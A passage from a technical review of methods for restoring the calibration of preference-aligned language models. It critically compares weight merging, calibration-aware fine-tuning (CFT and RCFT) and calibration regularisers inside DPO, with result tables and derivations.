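The explanation for the improvement is less convincing. Luo and colleagues interpret low entropy as a sign that the model commits early and stays equally confident through the later layers. But their formula gives the highest entropy when the logits are equal at every layer, so low entropy means that the logit is much higher at a few layers than at the rest. Choosing the layer separately for each question also may not matter much. Always starting three quarters of the way through the network gave an ECE of 2.8% for Llama on MMLU. The full method gave 2.4% in the same experiment and 2.9% in the main one.

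### Merging the two models' weights

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, change the model itself without training it. They mix the weights of the pretrained and aligned models, which in the simplest version means taking

$$\theta_\lambda=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{pretrained}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{aligned}}.$$

The main experiments mix the two sets of weights along an arc instead of a straight line, though both give nearly the same results. The mixing needs no training data and can run without a GPU.

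Gemma-3-12B's results include accuracy and ECE on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. IFEval measures how often a model follows explicit instructions. A higher ToxiGen score means safer text.

| $\lambda$ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained) | 42.4% | 2.4% | 19.4% | 43.2 |
| 0.4 | 44.3% | 21.9% | 40.7% | 43.3 |
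| 0.7 | 43.2% | 35.2% | 55.5% | 54.6 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 43.0% | 76.2% | 58.2 |
| 1 (aligned) | 39.8% | 53.3% | 77.1% | 86.4 |

At $\lambda=0.4$, the merged model is more accurate than either parent and has less than half the aligned model's calibration error. Adjusting the temperature could not have raised accuracy. But the merged model follows instructions only about half as often as the aligned model, and its safety score falls back to the pretrained model's level. Even at $\lambda=0.9$, where it follows instructions almost as well as the aligned model, it loses about two thirds of the safety gain from alignment. Hu and colleagues say that no merge is less safe than the pretrained model, which anyone can already download. On ToxiGen, however, all nine of their Qwen2.5-7B merges score one to three points below the pretrained model.

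The gain in accuracy also depends on the test. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, no merge of Gemma-3-12B beat the aligned model's 63.3%. For Llama-3.1-8B, a merge at $\lambda=0.9$ scored 51.0% on the same tasks, against 50.7% for the aligned model, and cut the ECE from 19.8% to 7.4%. But it also lowered the IFEval score from 73.0% to 39.2%.

Merging therefore loses the main advantage of a post-hoc correction, which is leaving the aligned model's behaviour unchanged. Hu and colleagues object that temperature scaling needs labels for each task and can't improve accuracy or open-ended writing. DACA removes the need for labels. Hu and colleagues report no results for a temperature-scaled model, so their experiments don't show what merging adds when calibration is the only aim.

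Their figures are also relevant to DACA's assumption that alignment improves the answers it changes. On MMLU-Pro, four of the eight aligned models they tested were 0.5 to 2.6 points less accurate than their pretrained versions.

### What each correction requires

Xiao and colleagues argue that the public often has only the final aligned model, but this argument supports some of these methods much better than others.

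| Method | Needs labelled answers | Needs a pretrained model | Can change answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, Platt, beta, isotonic | Yes | No | No |
| DACA | No | Yes, its output probabilities | No |
| Dual-Align | No | Yes, including its internal layers | No |
| Merging | Only to choose $\lambda$ | Yes, its weights | Yes |

DACA is the least demanding of the three methods that need a pretrained model, because that model can be unrelated to the aligned one. Luo and colleagues calibrated GPT-4o, whose pretrained version is not public, against three small open models. On MedMCQA, its ECE fell from 21.2% to 7.0% with Gemma-3-12B as the reference and to about 8% with Llama-3-8B or Qwen2.5-7B. The user still needs GPT-4o's probabilities for the answer letters. Merging requires the aligned model's own pretrained version, and Dual-Align in practice does too, because it matches the two models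 layer by layer.

Averaging a model's confidence over several orders of the options requires neither labels nor a pretrained model, but the results are inconsistent. Averaging lowered the ECE of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct on MMLU from 23.7% to 13.9% in the 2025 experiments, but raised the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B from 10.8% to 12.6% in the 2026 experiments.

Avoiding labels is also less of an advantage than it looks, because checking a model's calibration requires some correct answers. With 200 labelled questions and an accuracy of 70%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 3 points, which is small enough to detect the errors of 10 to 25 points common in aligned models. The same questions would also be enough to fit a reasonable temperature.

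## Retraining after alignment to restore calibration

A developer with a few thousand labelled questions can also train the aligned model on them. Xiao and colleagues do this in two ways. Calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT) trains the model to give the right letter. Regularised CFT (RCFT) also trains it on the text of the questions and adds a penalty meant to keep confidence close to accuracy. Unlike temperature scaling, both methods change the model's weights, so they can raise the model's accuracy but may also alter its other behaviour.

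### Why they retrain after alignment

Xiao and colleagues retrain models after alignment because outsiders often have only the final model. This reason applies to outsiders working with public weights, but not to those working with a closed model such as GPT-4o or to a developer who has every earlier version.

Their design also has an advantage that has nothing to do with availability. The training labels are correct answers to four-option questions, which is what the calibration test measures. If $c$ is the correct letter for question $x$, the CFT loss is

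$$\mathcal L_{\text{CFT}}=-\log \pi_\theta(c\mid x).$$

This is ordinary log loss, without $\beta$ or a reference model. In the earlier exam example, where DPO left the model 99.7% confident in an answer that was right 40% of the time, CFT would lower the confidence to 40%. But a model that memorises its training questions can still be overconfident on new ones.

### The target model and the two regimes

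Xiao and colleagues also offer a theory of when calibration costs no accuracy. They picture the author of an exam as drawing the position of each right answer from a probability distribution over the four letters. A forecaster who knew that distribution would be perfectly calibrated but not necessarily accurate, since it might give every letter 25%. Xiao and colleagues therefore define a target model as the most accurate one that has no calibration error:

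$$\max_\theta\;\text{ACC}(\pi_\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\text{ECE}(\pi_\theta)=0.$$

The target's accuracy, $a^*$, is the critical accuracy. A model less accurate than this is in the calibratable regime, where the ECE can fall to zero without any loss of accuracy. A more accurate model is in the non-calibratable regime and must have some calibration error, since otherwise it would itself be the target.

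To put bounds on the error, Xiao and colleagues measure the average distance between a model's option confidences $\hat p$ and the target's, $p^*$. They call it the target calibration error:

$$\text{TCE}=\mathbb E_x\,\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}\bigl|p^*_j(x)-\hat p_j(x)\bigr|.$$

Three theorems relate this distance to a model's accuracy $a$ and to its cw-ECE:

- For every accuracy $a$, there is some model with TCE ≤ $2\,|a^*-a|$.
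- For every model with accuracy $a$, there is a constant $C$ between 0 and 1 such that TCE ≥ $C\,|a^*-a|$.
- For every model, cw-ECE ≤ TCE.

The two bounds on TCE assume that a model can represent any probability distribution over responses.

The upper bound holds for at least one model at each accuracy, but other models with the same accuracy can have far higher calibration error. Xiao and colleagues describe those models as poorly trained and say that fine-tuning can easily improve them. The bound is also looser than necessary because the proof leaves out the division by $K$. With four options, the same argument gives $|a^*-a|/2$. If the critical accuracy is 60%, some model with 50% accuracy therefore has a TCE of at most 0.05, rather than 0.20.

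The lower bound is weak because $C$ depends on the model and can be close to zero. Suppose the target gives A 0.41 and B 0.39, and a second model swaps the two numbers. The second model picks a different letter, but the swap adds only 0.01 to the TCE for that question. Xiao and colleagues leave the size of $C$ as an open problem. A large TCE doesn't imply a large ECE, since the third theorem bounds the ECE only from above.

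That theorem requires the target's probabilities to be the true chances for each question, which is a stronger condition than calibration. Suppose the most likely letter is right on 85% of the easy questions and 55% of the hard ones, with equal numbers of each, and the other three letters share the rest evenly. A model that gives this letter a probability of 0.70 on every question is calibrated and as accurate as possible, so it meets the definition of the target. A second model that gives it 0.71 on the easy questions and 0.69 on the hard ones has a TCE of only 0.005, but its cw-ECE is 0.07 because both confidences are 14 points from the actual accuracy.

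If models can represent any distribution, as the bounds assume, every accuracy they can reach is calibratable, so there is no non-calibratable regime. Suppose a model is right 83% of the time whichever letter it chooses, and when it is wrong, the other three letters are equally likely to be right. If we replace its confidences with 0.83 for the chosen letter and 0.057 for each of the others, its answers stay the same and both conf-ECE and cw-ECE drop to zero. For a less even model, we can measure how often each of the four letters is right for each letter the model chooses, and use those frequencies as its confidences. If another letter is right more often than the chosen one, switching to it raises accuracy. The regime can exist only in a family of models that can't make these adjustments. A single training run may well have to trade accuracy against calibration, but a later correction to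 the outputs can avoid this.

Nobody has observed the target model, and Xiao and colleagues say that finding the critical accuracy for a given architecture is an open problem. They assign models to regimes from the results of training, so their theory can be used to label those results but could not have predicted them. Aligned models count as calibratable because CFT improved their calibration without reducing accuracy, and RCFT models count as non-calibratable because their accuracy rose a lot and some calibration error remained.

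### The RCFT loss and the EM algorithm

RCFT turns the condition that the ECE be zero into a penalty with weight $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{RCFT}}=-\log\pi_\theta(c\mid x)-\sum_{t=2}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(x^t\mid x^1,\dots,x^{t-1})+\lambda\,D\bigl(p(x),\hat p(x)\bigr).$$

Here $x^1,\dots,x^T$ are the tokens of the question and its options, $p(x)$ is an estimate of the calibrated option confidences, and $D$ is the mean squared difference between that estimate and the model's own confidences. In the main experiments, $\lambda$ is 1. Xiao and colleagues found that adding the penalty to CFT made little difference, so they report CFT without it. The reported CFT is therefore ordinary supervised fine-tuning on answer letters.

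The EM algorithm supplies the estimate $p(x)$. Each round has three steps:

1. Sort the training questions into equal-width bins by the model's top confidence.
2. Compute the accuracy $q_m$ in each bin $m$. This becomes the target for the top option on every question in the bin, and the other options share $1-q_m$.
3. Train the model on the full loss with these targets, and return to step 1.

The convergence proof covers only binary choices.

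To divide the remaining probability, Xiao and colleagues set the target for each losing option $j$ to

$$p_j(x)=\alpha\tanh\bigl(\gamma\,\hat p_j(x)\bigr)+b,$$

where the constants keep the options in the model's order and make the targets add up to 1. Suppose 70% of the answers in the bin from 0.9 to 1.0 are right, and one question in it has option confidences of 0.94, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. The top option's target is 0.70. In the simpler version of the formula, which sets $b=\alpha$, the others get about 0.103, 0.102 and 0.095. The model gave its second choice three times the probability of its last, but the targets for the two are almost equal. The penalty therefore pushes the model to discard most of what it knows about the losing options.

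A more serious weakness is that the bin accuracies come from the training questions. If the model memorises enough of them to get 97% right in a bin, the target for that bin rises to 0.97, even if the model gets only 80% of similar new questions right. The penalty then encourages the overconfidence it is meant to prevent. Measuring the accuracies on held-out questions would avoid this.

### Calibration results on four models

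Xiao and colleagues tested both methods on aligned versions of Llama 3.1, Vicuna, Olmo 2 and Mistral, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They took 3,000 training questions and 2,000 test questions from MMLU, MedMCQA and OpenBookQA (elementary science questions). They used ARC-Challenge, the harder part of the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, as a new domain. They trained for five passes through the questions, using QLoRA to save memory. QLoRA compresses and freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

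The table gives the conf-ECE on each test. "Exams" means the 2,000 questions from the same sources as the training data.

| Model and test | Aligned | Temperature | CFT | RCFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, exams | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.090 |
| Vicuna, exams | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.047 |
| Olmo, exams | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.099 |
| Mistral, exams | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.098 |
| Llama, ARC | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.081 |
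| Vicuna, ARC | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 | 0.067 |
| Olmo, ARC | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 | 0.078 |
| Mistral, ARC | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 | 0.073 |

CFT has the lowest error on the exams for all four models. Its lead is widest for Llama, where it cut the conf-ECE from 0.1953 to 0.0239, while temperature scaling reduced it only to 0.1126. On ARC, temperature scaling does as well as CFT or better for Llama and Vicuna, but much worse for Olmo and Mistral. These results partly support Xiao and colleagues' argument that a temperature fitted to one set of questions may not suit another.

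The cw-ECE results are less favourable to CFT. On the exams, temperature scaling beat CFT on every model (for Olmo, by 0.036 to 0.080). On ARC, CFT was better on three of the four models. CFT's advantage on familiar questions is therefore limited to the top option.

The temperature baseline for Llama also looks weak. Using a single temperature and no labels, Luo and colleagues reduced the ECE of the same institute's DPO version of Llama 3.1 from 25.1% to 5.4%. The questions differed, but a temperature chosen with labels to minimise the ECE should not do much worse.

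The label-smoothing baseline raises a similar doubt. It trains on the same answers as CFT but with a target of $1-\varepsilon$ for the correct letter, so the two methods are nearly identical when $\varepsilon$ is small. Yet label smoothing left Llama's conf-ECE at 0.190. With the usual $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 and an accuracy of 64%, it should lower the best-fitting confidence by only about 5 points, so either the smoothing was unusually strong or the two training runs differed in some other way.

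Xiao and colleagues used ten bins, a choice that an anonymous reviewer questioned. Theory suggests using about the cube root of the sample size, which is 14 for 3,000 questions. They replied that the best number also depends on how abruptly the model's outputs can change, which is hard to estimate for a language model, and called the theoretical rate "primarily of academic interest". When they repeated the comparison with 14 bins, CFT still lowered every model's conf-ECE, but it beat temperature scaling in five of eight cases instead of six.

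The change comes from Olmo's results. With 14 bins, temperature scaling did better than CFT on both Olmo tests, and its conf-ECE on ARC fell from 0.116 to 0.027. Changing the number of bins would rarely lower it that much on its own. Xiao and colleagues may also have refitted the temperature, because they choose the one with the lowest binned ECE. Either way, the comparison between CFT and temperature scaling is less stable than the main results suggest.

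### Accuracy and response quality

Both methods raised accuracy, RCFT by far the most on the exams.

| Model | Exams: aligned | CFT | RCFT | ARC: aligned | CFT | RCFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 62.3% | 64.1% | 83.4% | 78.1% | 80.0% | 79.9% |
| Vicuna | 43.4% | 44.8% | 60.2% | 52.3% | 61.7% | 60.4% |
| Olmo | 62.1% | 66.1% | 85.1% | 66.4% | 70.9% | 71.0% |
| Mistral | 63.3% | 65.1% | 83.0% | 75.7% | 78.6% | 77.7% |

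RCFT's gain is hard to explain. CFT used the same 3,000 answers, so the extra 19 points for Llama must come from the question text, which doesn't indicate the right option. Xiao and colleagues attribute the gain to knowledge the model picks up from that text. Scientific knowledge should also help on ARC, because OpenBookQA covers similar material, but RCFT was no more accurate than CFT there.

If some test questions also appeared in the training set, that could explain a gain limited to the familiar exams, though CFT should then have benefited too. Xiao and colleagues report no check for duplicates. They also describe the data inconsistently, giving 3,000 training questions in total in the main text but 3,500 from MedMCQA alone in an appendix. Until someone explains the gain, RCFT's accuracy figures are weak evidence of how the method would perform on new questions.

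Retraining on exam answers might also have damaged the model's ordinary responses. To check, Xiao and colleagues used AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks on which a GPT-4 or GPT-4o judge compares responses to open-ended instructions. In direct AlpacaEval comparisons with the original aligned models, the CFT models won between 46% and 62% of the time, and the RCFT models between 46% and 50%. Against GPT-4o, no win rate changed by more than two points. On Arena-Hard, against GPT-4, none changed by more than one.

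CFT seems to have roughly preserved response quality, though the results are not entirely consistent. Olmo won 62% of its direct comparisons after CFT but did slightly worse than before against GPT-4o. Vicuna won only 1% of its Arena-Hard comparisons before CFT, so that test could hardly have detected a decline. None of the benchmarks was designed to test safety, which can deteriorate separately, as it did in Hu and colleagues' merging experiments.

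### What the calibration penalty adds

Xiao and colleagues also trained each model with different values of $\lambda$, keeping the loss on questions and answers. Each cell gives the conf-ECE and the accuracy on the exams.

| Model | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=0.4$ | $\lambda=1$ (RCFT) | $\lambda=1.8$ | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.088, 89.6% | 0.154, 84.1% | 0.090, 83.4% | 0.018, 43.7% | 0.000, 24.8% |
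| Vicuna | 0.122, 83.2% | 0.162, 73.2% | 0.047, 60.2% | 0.105, 38.8% | 0.013, 22.9% |
| Olmo | 0.100, 88.5% | 0.177, 84.3% | 0.099, 85.1% | 0.004, 49.0% | 0.003, 27.7% |
| Mistral | 0.098, 90.9% | 0.132, 80.9% | 0.098, 83.0% | 0.037, 42.2% | 0.002, 26.7% |

At the chosen weight of $\lambda = 1$, the penalty barely changes the ECE of Llama (0.0897 against 0.0883 without it), Olmo or Mistral, and their accuracy falls by 3 to 8 points. Only Vicuna becomes clearly better calibrated, and its accuracy falls by 23 points. At $\lambda = 0.4$, calibration is worse than at zero for all four models, although Xiao and colleagues write that it generally improves as $\lambda$ increases. At 1.8, the ECE is low for three of the models, but all four are less accurate than they were before any retraining.

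Assuming Llama's calibration error is almost all overconfidence, the penalty lowered its average confidence from about 98% to about 92%. But its accuracy also fell by six points, so the gap between confidence and accuracy stayed the same.

With the penalty alone, accuracy falls to that of random guessing. This is surprising, because the targets keep the options in the model's own order, and matching them exactly would leave its answers unchanged. A feedback loop could be the cause. If an update lowers accuracy, the next round's targets are lower too, and the penalty does nothing to raise accuracy again, since a model that gives every letter 25% satisfies it completely.

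Xiao and colleagues see the ablation as evidence of a trade-off between accuracy and calibration. An obvious alternative is to train without the penalty and then fit a temperature. Llama would keep its 89.6% accuracy, and if the temperature worked as well as it usually does, the model would also be better calibrated than under RCFT. Xiao and colleagues don't report trying this, so their results don't show that the penalty is worth having.

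### Undoing alignment or teaching the exam

Xiao and colleagues give two conflicting explanations for how CFT restores calibration without a calibration penalty. In the main text, they say the model learns facts about the subject, such as that polysaccharides rarely induce antibodies. In an appendix, they say CFT teaches "patterns rather than knowledge", and that this is why accuracy hardly changes. The accuracy figures fit the second explanation better. CFT raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points on the exams it trained the model for and by 2 to 9 points on ARC. New facts should have helped most on the exams, whereas practice at answering with a letter could help on any multiple-choice test.

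Practice of this kind can greatly affect scores. *Task Contamination* (2023) searches the fine-tuning data of Alpaca and Vicuna, two models built on LLaMA, for examples of the tasks used to test them. Vicuna's data contained 33 examples of a task on whether one sentence implies another, and its score on the task was 10.6% higher than LLaMA's. Alpaca's data contained none, and its score was 3.1% higher. The two models differ in other ways, so the examples may not explain the whole difference. CFT uses 3,000 examples, compared with the 33 in Vicuna's data.

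There is good independent evidence that training on answer letters improves calibration even when accuracy barely changes. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* reports results for Qwen3 models trained on 500 CommonsenseQA questions with plain log loss on the answer. On CommonsenseQA, ECE fell from 29.9% to 7.4% for the smallest model and from 16.8% to 6.0% for the largest. On OpenBookQA, which the models had not been trained on, ECE fell from 19.0% to 4.6% and from 7.2% to 4.3%, respectively. No model's accuracy on either test rose by more than about two points. The models must have learned something about how confident to be that carried over to another set of multiple-choice questions.

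Training on letters can also make a model overconfident, as happened on MMLU when He and colleagues trained a pretrained model on the letters of an easy word-matching task. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on material a model already knows makes it overconfident, while new material improves its calibration. This may explain the result, since He and colleagues' model already knew most of the word-matching answers and perfect accuracy was possible. The exam questions in CFT are harder, so the model keeps making mistakes in training, and log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. CFT may therefore work only if the training questions are hard enough for the model.

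Xiao and colleagues say in a lay summary that CFT restores a property that preference alignment took away, but their results don't show that it works by reversing preference collapse. If it did, the retrained models should favour preferred responses less strongly than before. After CFT, the share of UltraFeedback pairs on which a model gave the preferred response a higher probability rose slightly for all four models, from 73.0% to 74.6% for Llama. This share doesn't measure how strongly a model favours a response, so the collapse could still have eased. But it is at least as likely that CFT corrected the models' confidence in answer letters without changing their preferences between longer responses.

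The mechanism matters little for getting calibrated answers to multiple-choice questions, but it matters a great deal for other uses, because a model that has only learned how confident to be when choosing a letter may still be just as overconfident when it writes a paragraph. Results on ARC can't show which mechanism is at work, since ARC uses the same four-letter format as the training data. A better test would be to apply CFT to the pretrained model too, and then measure both models' confidence in another format. If CFT undoes a specific effect of alignment, it should improve the pretrained model's calibration much less.

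The results also come from a single training recipe, with no repeated runs to show how much they vary. This is a concern because *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports that the quality of confidence scores after supervised fine-tuning depends considerably on the number of training examples and can drop sharply from one pass through the data to the next. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the original paper, reports a conf-ECE of 0.2408 on familiar exams for the same Llama model after another run of CFT with a calibration term in the loss.

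## Standard calibration regularisers inside the preference loss

CFT repairs a model's confidence after preference training. A developer who controls the preference training could instead try to prevent the damage by adding a calibration regulariser to the preference loss. Label smoothing, focal loss and the entropy penalty curb overconfidence in ordinary classifiers, and their formulas carry over easily to DPO because its loss has the form of a two-class classifier's loss. But in DPO they soften the pair probability, which can be perfectly calibrated even when the model's confidence in an answer letter is far too high.

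### How the regularisers work in classification

Each regulariser weakens, in a different way, the pressure that log loss puts on a network to keep raising its confidence.

Label smoothing takes a share $\alpha$ of the target away from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all $K$ classes:

$$\tilde y_j=(1-\alpha)\,y_j+\frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

With four options and $\alpha=0.1$, label smoothing sets the target at 0.925 for the right answer and 0.025 for each of the others. The loss is lowest when the right answer's logit is 3.6 above the rest, and it rises if the gap grows further. In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) used smoothing to cut the ECE of an image network on CIFAR-100 from 0.150 to 0.024. The ECE also fell from 0.071 to 0.035 on ImageNet and from 0.056 to 0.019 in English–German translation. Temperature scaling did slightly better in all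 three cases, and smoothing worsened the translation model's log loss.

Focal loss multiplies the log loss by a factor that shrinks as the probability $s_c$ of the correct class rises:

$$-(1-s_c)^\gamma\log s_c.$$

Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) explain in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* that examples the network already classifies confidently contribute very little gradient under this loss, so training inflates the weights less. With $\gamma=3$, the ECE of one network on CIFAR-100 fell from 17.5% to 5.1%.

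The entropy penalty subtracts $\lambda H(s)$ from the log loss, where the entropy $H(s)=-\sum_j s_j\log s_j$ is highest when the probabilities are equal. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues show that it is closely related to label smoothing in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (2017). Both methods penalise a KL divergence between the prediction and the uniform distribution, but in opposite directions. Pereyra and colleagues report lower error rates and better language modelling but do not report calibration errors, so their results are only indirect evidence about calibration.

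These methods offset one bias with another, so a network that can overfit more needs more softening. Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, trained networks of several sizes on CIFAR-10. The smallest had its lowest ECE with $\gamma=0$, which is plain log loss with no softening, while the best $\gamma$ was 1 for a larger network and 2 for the largest. With only a tenth of the training data, the best $\gamma$ for the largest network rose to 3.

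Softening also has a drawback, because it applies to right and wrong answers alike. Singh, Bay and colleagues (2021), in *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and Its Impact on Refinement*, give an example where label smoothing lowered the ECE from 4.80 to 3.93 but also lowered the AUROC from 90% to 78%. The network's confidence matched its accuracy more closely on average, but became a worse guide to which answers were right. Han, Yang and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Selective Learning* that regularising every example equally can leave a model underconfident on easy examples and still overconfident on hard ones.

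### The best pair probability under each loss

In DPO, the two classes are "the first response wins" and "the second response wins". Let $\eta$ be the share of people who prefer the first response, $u=\beta[\Delta(y_1)-\Delta(y_2)]$ that response's preference score, and $s=\sigma(u)$ the pair probability. The DPO loss is a proper scoring rule for $s$, so the average loss is lowest at $s=\eta$. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) gives the same result in terms of $u$, whose best value is $\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$. With enough accurate labels, the DPO loss already calibrates the pair probability, so a regulariser can only distort it.

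Each regulariser moves the minimum. In DPO, smoothing by $\varepsilon$ usually means a target of $1-\varepsilon$ for the recorded winner, so $\varepsilon=0.05$ matches $\alpha=0.1$ in the two-class version of the formula above. Averaging over labels gives

$$s^*=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,\eta.$$

For the entropy penalty, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

$$\eta=s^*+\lambda\,s^*(1-s^*)\log\frac{s^*}{1-s^*}.$$

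For focal loss, the general result of Charoenphakdee and colleagues reduces with two classes to

$$\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}=\frac{s^*}{1-s^*}\cdot\frac{\varphi(1-s^*)}{\varphi(s^*)},\qquad \varphi(v)=(1-v)^\gamma-\gamma(1-v)^{\gamma-1}v\log v.$$

The table applies these formulas to pairs with different levels of agreement. The last column also describes a pair with a single label that the model has memorised.

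| Loss | 50% agree | 70% agree | 90% agree | All agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Smoothing, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Entropy penalty, $\lambda=0.5$ | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Focal loss, $\gamma=3$ | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

Smoothing and the entropy penalty cap the probability the model learns for memorised pairs, which is useful because most preference pairs have only one label. Focal loss sets no cap, but it slows training sharply. At a pair probability of 0.9 and $\gamma=3$, its gradient is only 0.4% of log loss's, so training will usually stop with the probability well short of 1.

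Focal loss is not a proper score. Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove that its optimum with two classes is always underconfident unless the true split is even or unanimous. With more than two classes, it can be underconfident or overconfident. They also give a formula that recovers the true probability from the model's output, but for a fully trained model the result is only what log loss would have given directly.

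Mukhoti and colleagues tested one two-class dataset, in which sentences are classified as positive or negative, and their findings on it fit this result. Focal loss with $\gamma=3$ raised the ECE from 7.4% to 16.1%, and the best temperature afterwards was 0.5, so the network had become underconfident. Label smoothing lowered the ECE to 4.8% on the same data. Although this is only one network on one dataset, it shows that a regulariser's effect on 100 classes is a poor guide to its effect on two.

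### From pair probabilities to answer letters

Suppose smoothing works as intended and holds a memorised pair at a probability of 0.9. PyTorch's *DPOLoss* documentation gives 0.1 to 0.5 as the typical range for $\beta$, with 0.1 as the default. At that default, a pair probability of 0.9 still means a log-probability gap of about 22 nats (units of natural logarithm), as calculated earlier.

If the chosen response has 200 tokens and the rejected one keeps its old probability, a 22-nat gap comes to 0.11 nats per token. That raises a token's probability from 0.50 to only about 0.56. If the two responses are single answer letters, the whole gap falls on one token and multiplies the odds between the letters by 3.5 billion. Even at $\beta=0.5$, the odds rise by a factor of 81. A model that began with 25% on each letter would then give the preferred letter 96%, assuming the same gap over each of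 the other three.

Producing a reasonable confidence in a letter would take much stronger smoothing. A model that starts with 25% on each letter and finishes with 70% on one and 10% on each of the others has odds of 7 to 1 between the winner and any other letter. At $\beta=0.1$ those odds correspond to a pair probability of 0.55, so $\varepsilon$ would have to be 0.45, close to the 0.5 at which the loss no longer distinguishes the winner from the loser.

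The earlier exam example shows the effect when the labels already reflect the true uncertainty. In that example, A is right on 40% of the questions and each other letter on 20%. The reference model gives each letter a probability of 25%, and $\beta$ is 0.1.

| Loss | Pair probability, A against B | Confidence in A |
|---|---|---|
| Correct values | 0.667 | 40% |
| DPO | 0.667 | 99.7% |
| Smoothing, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | 0.633 | 98.7% |
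| Entropy penalty, $\lambda=0.5$ | 0.612 | 97.0% |
| Focal loss, $\gamma=3$ | 0.548 | 69% |

Every regulariser reduces the confidence in A, but leaves it much too high and makes the pair probability less accurate. Focal loss gets closest to the correct confidence because it shrinks the preference score from 0.69 to 0.19. Plain DPO would reach the same confidence in A if $\beta$ were raised from 0.1 to 0.36, and $\beta=1$ would lower it to 40% while keeping the pair probability correct. In this example, the regularisers are an indirect and less accurate way of raising $\beta$.

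In an ordinary classifier, smoothing and entropy penalties pull predictions towards the uniform distribution, which represents complete uncertainty about the answer, whereas in DPO they pull the pair probability towards 0.5, which means that training hasn't changed the odds between the two responses. They therefore pull the model towards its reference, however confident the reference is. If the reference gives A 97% and each other letter 1%, the trained model can have a pair probability of 0.5 for every pair of letters and still be 97% confident in A.

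This could help when the reference model is well calibrated, as the SFT version of Mistral was before DPO turned it into Zephyr. It would not help a model that is already overconfident after SFT. Even with a calibrated reference, the regulariser can only limit the overconfidence that preference training adds. In the exam example, any pair probability above 0.5 for A raises the model's confidence in A above the correct 40% it started with.

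### Conservative and robust DPO

The people who brought label smoothing into DPO had a different purpose, which was to handle wrong labels. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, study preference data in which each label has a fixed chance $\varepsilon$ of pointing the wrong way. They attribute the smoothed loss to Mitchell (2023), who called it conservative DPO:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{cDPO}}=-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(u)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-u),$$

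where $u$ is now the score of the recorded winner over the recorded loser. The gradient is zero at a pair probability of $1-\varepsilon$, and beyond that point it pulls the score back.

Chowdhury and colleagues object that this loss is biased. Suppose 90% of people prefer a response, but 10% of labels are slips. The recorded share is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Plain DPO converges to 0.82, which is already too low, and conservative DPO with $\varepsilon=0.1$ lowers it further, to 0.76. Their alternative, robust DPO, subtracts the swapped loss instead of adding it:

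$$\mathcal L_{\text{rDPO}}=\frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(u)+\varepsilon\log\sigma(-u)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Averaged over random labelling errors, this loss equals the DPO loss on clean labels, so its optimum is 0.90. Under the paper's assumptions, robust DPO needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO on clean labels. That is 1.6 times as many when 10% of the labels are wrong and 25 times as many when 40% are.

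Conservative DPO therefore softens the pair probability, while robust DPO sharpens it. In Hugging Face's widely used TRL training library, developers set the noise rate for both methods through the same argument, `label_smoothing` (*TRL documentation*). A developer who set it to 0.1 with robust DPO, hoping to reduce overconfidence, would increase overconfidence instead.

Robust DPO also does not protect against memorisation. Chowdhury and colleagues show that its gradient weight on each pair is the DPO weight plus $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$. At a pair probability of 0.9 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the weight is 0.10 under DPO, zero under conservative DPO and 0.225 under robust DPO. Because robust DPO's weight never reaches zero, training keeps raising the score of a memorised pair with only one label, without limit.

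Their experiments compare the losses on rewards and win rates, neither of which measures confidence. In the first experiment, the researchers trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier labelled the better of two continuations, and they then flipped 40% of the labels. In the second, they trained two models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, with $\varepsilon=0.1$ for both corrected losses. The table gives the average reward after 1,000 steps and the improvement in win rate over the SFT model.

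| Test | DPO | Conservative | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 40% flipped | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Dialogue, GPT-2-large | 22.2% | 18.3% | 24.3% |
| Dialogue, Llama-2-7B | 45.8% | 39.2% | 51.2% |

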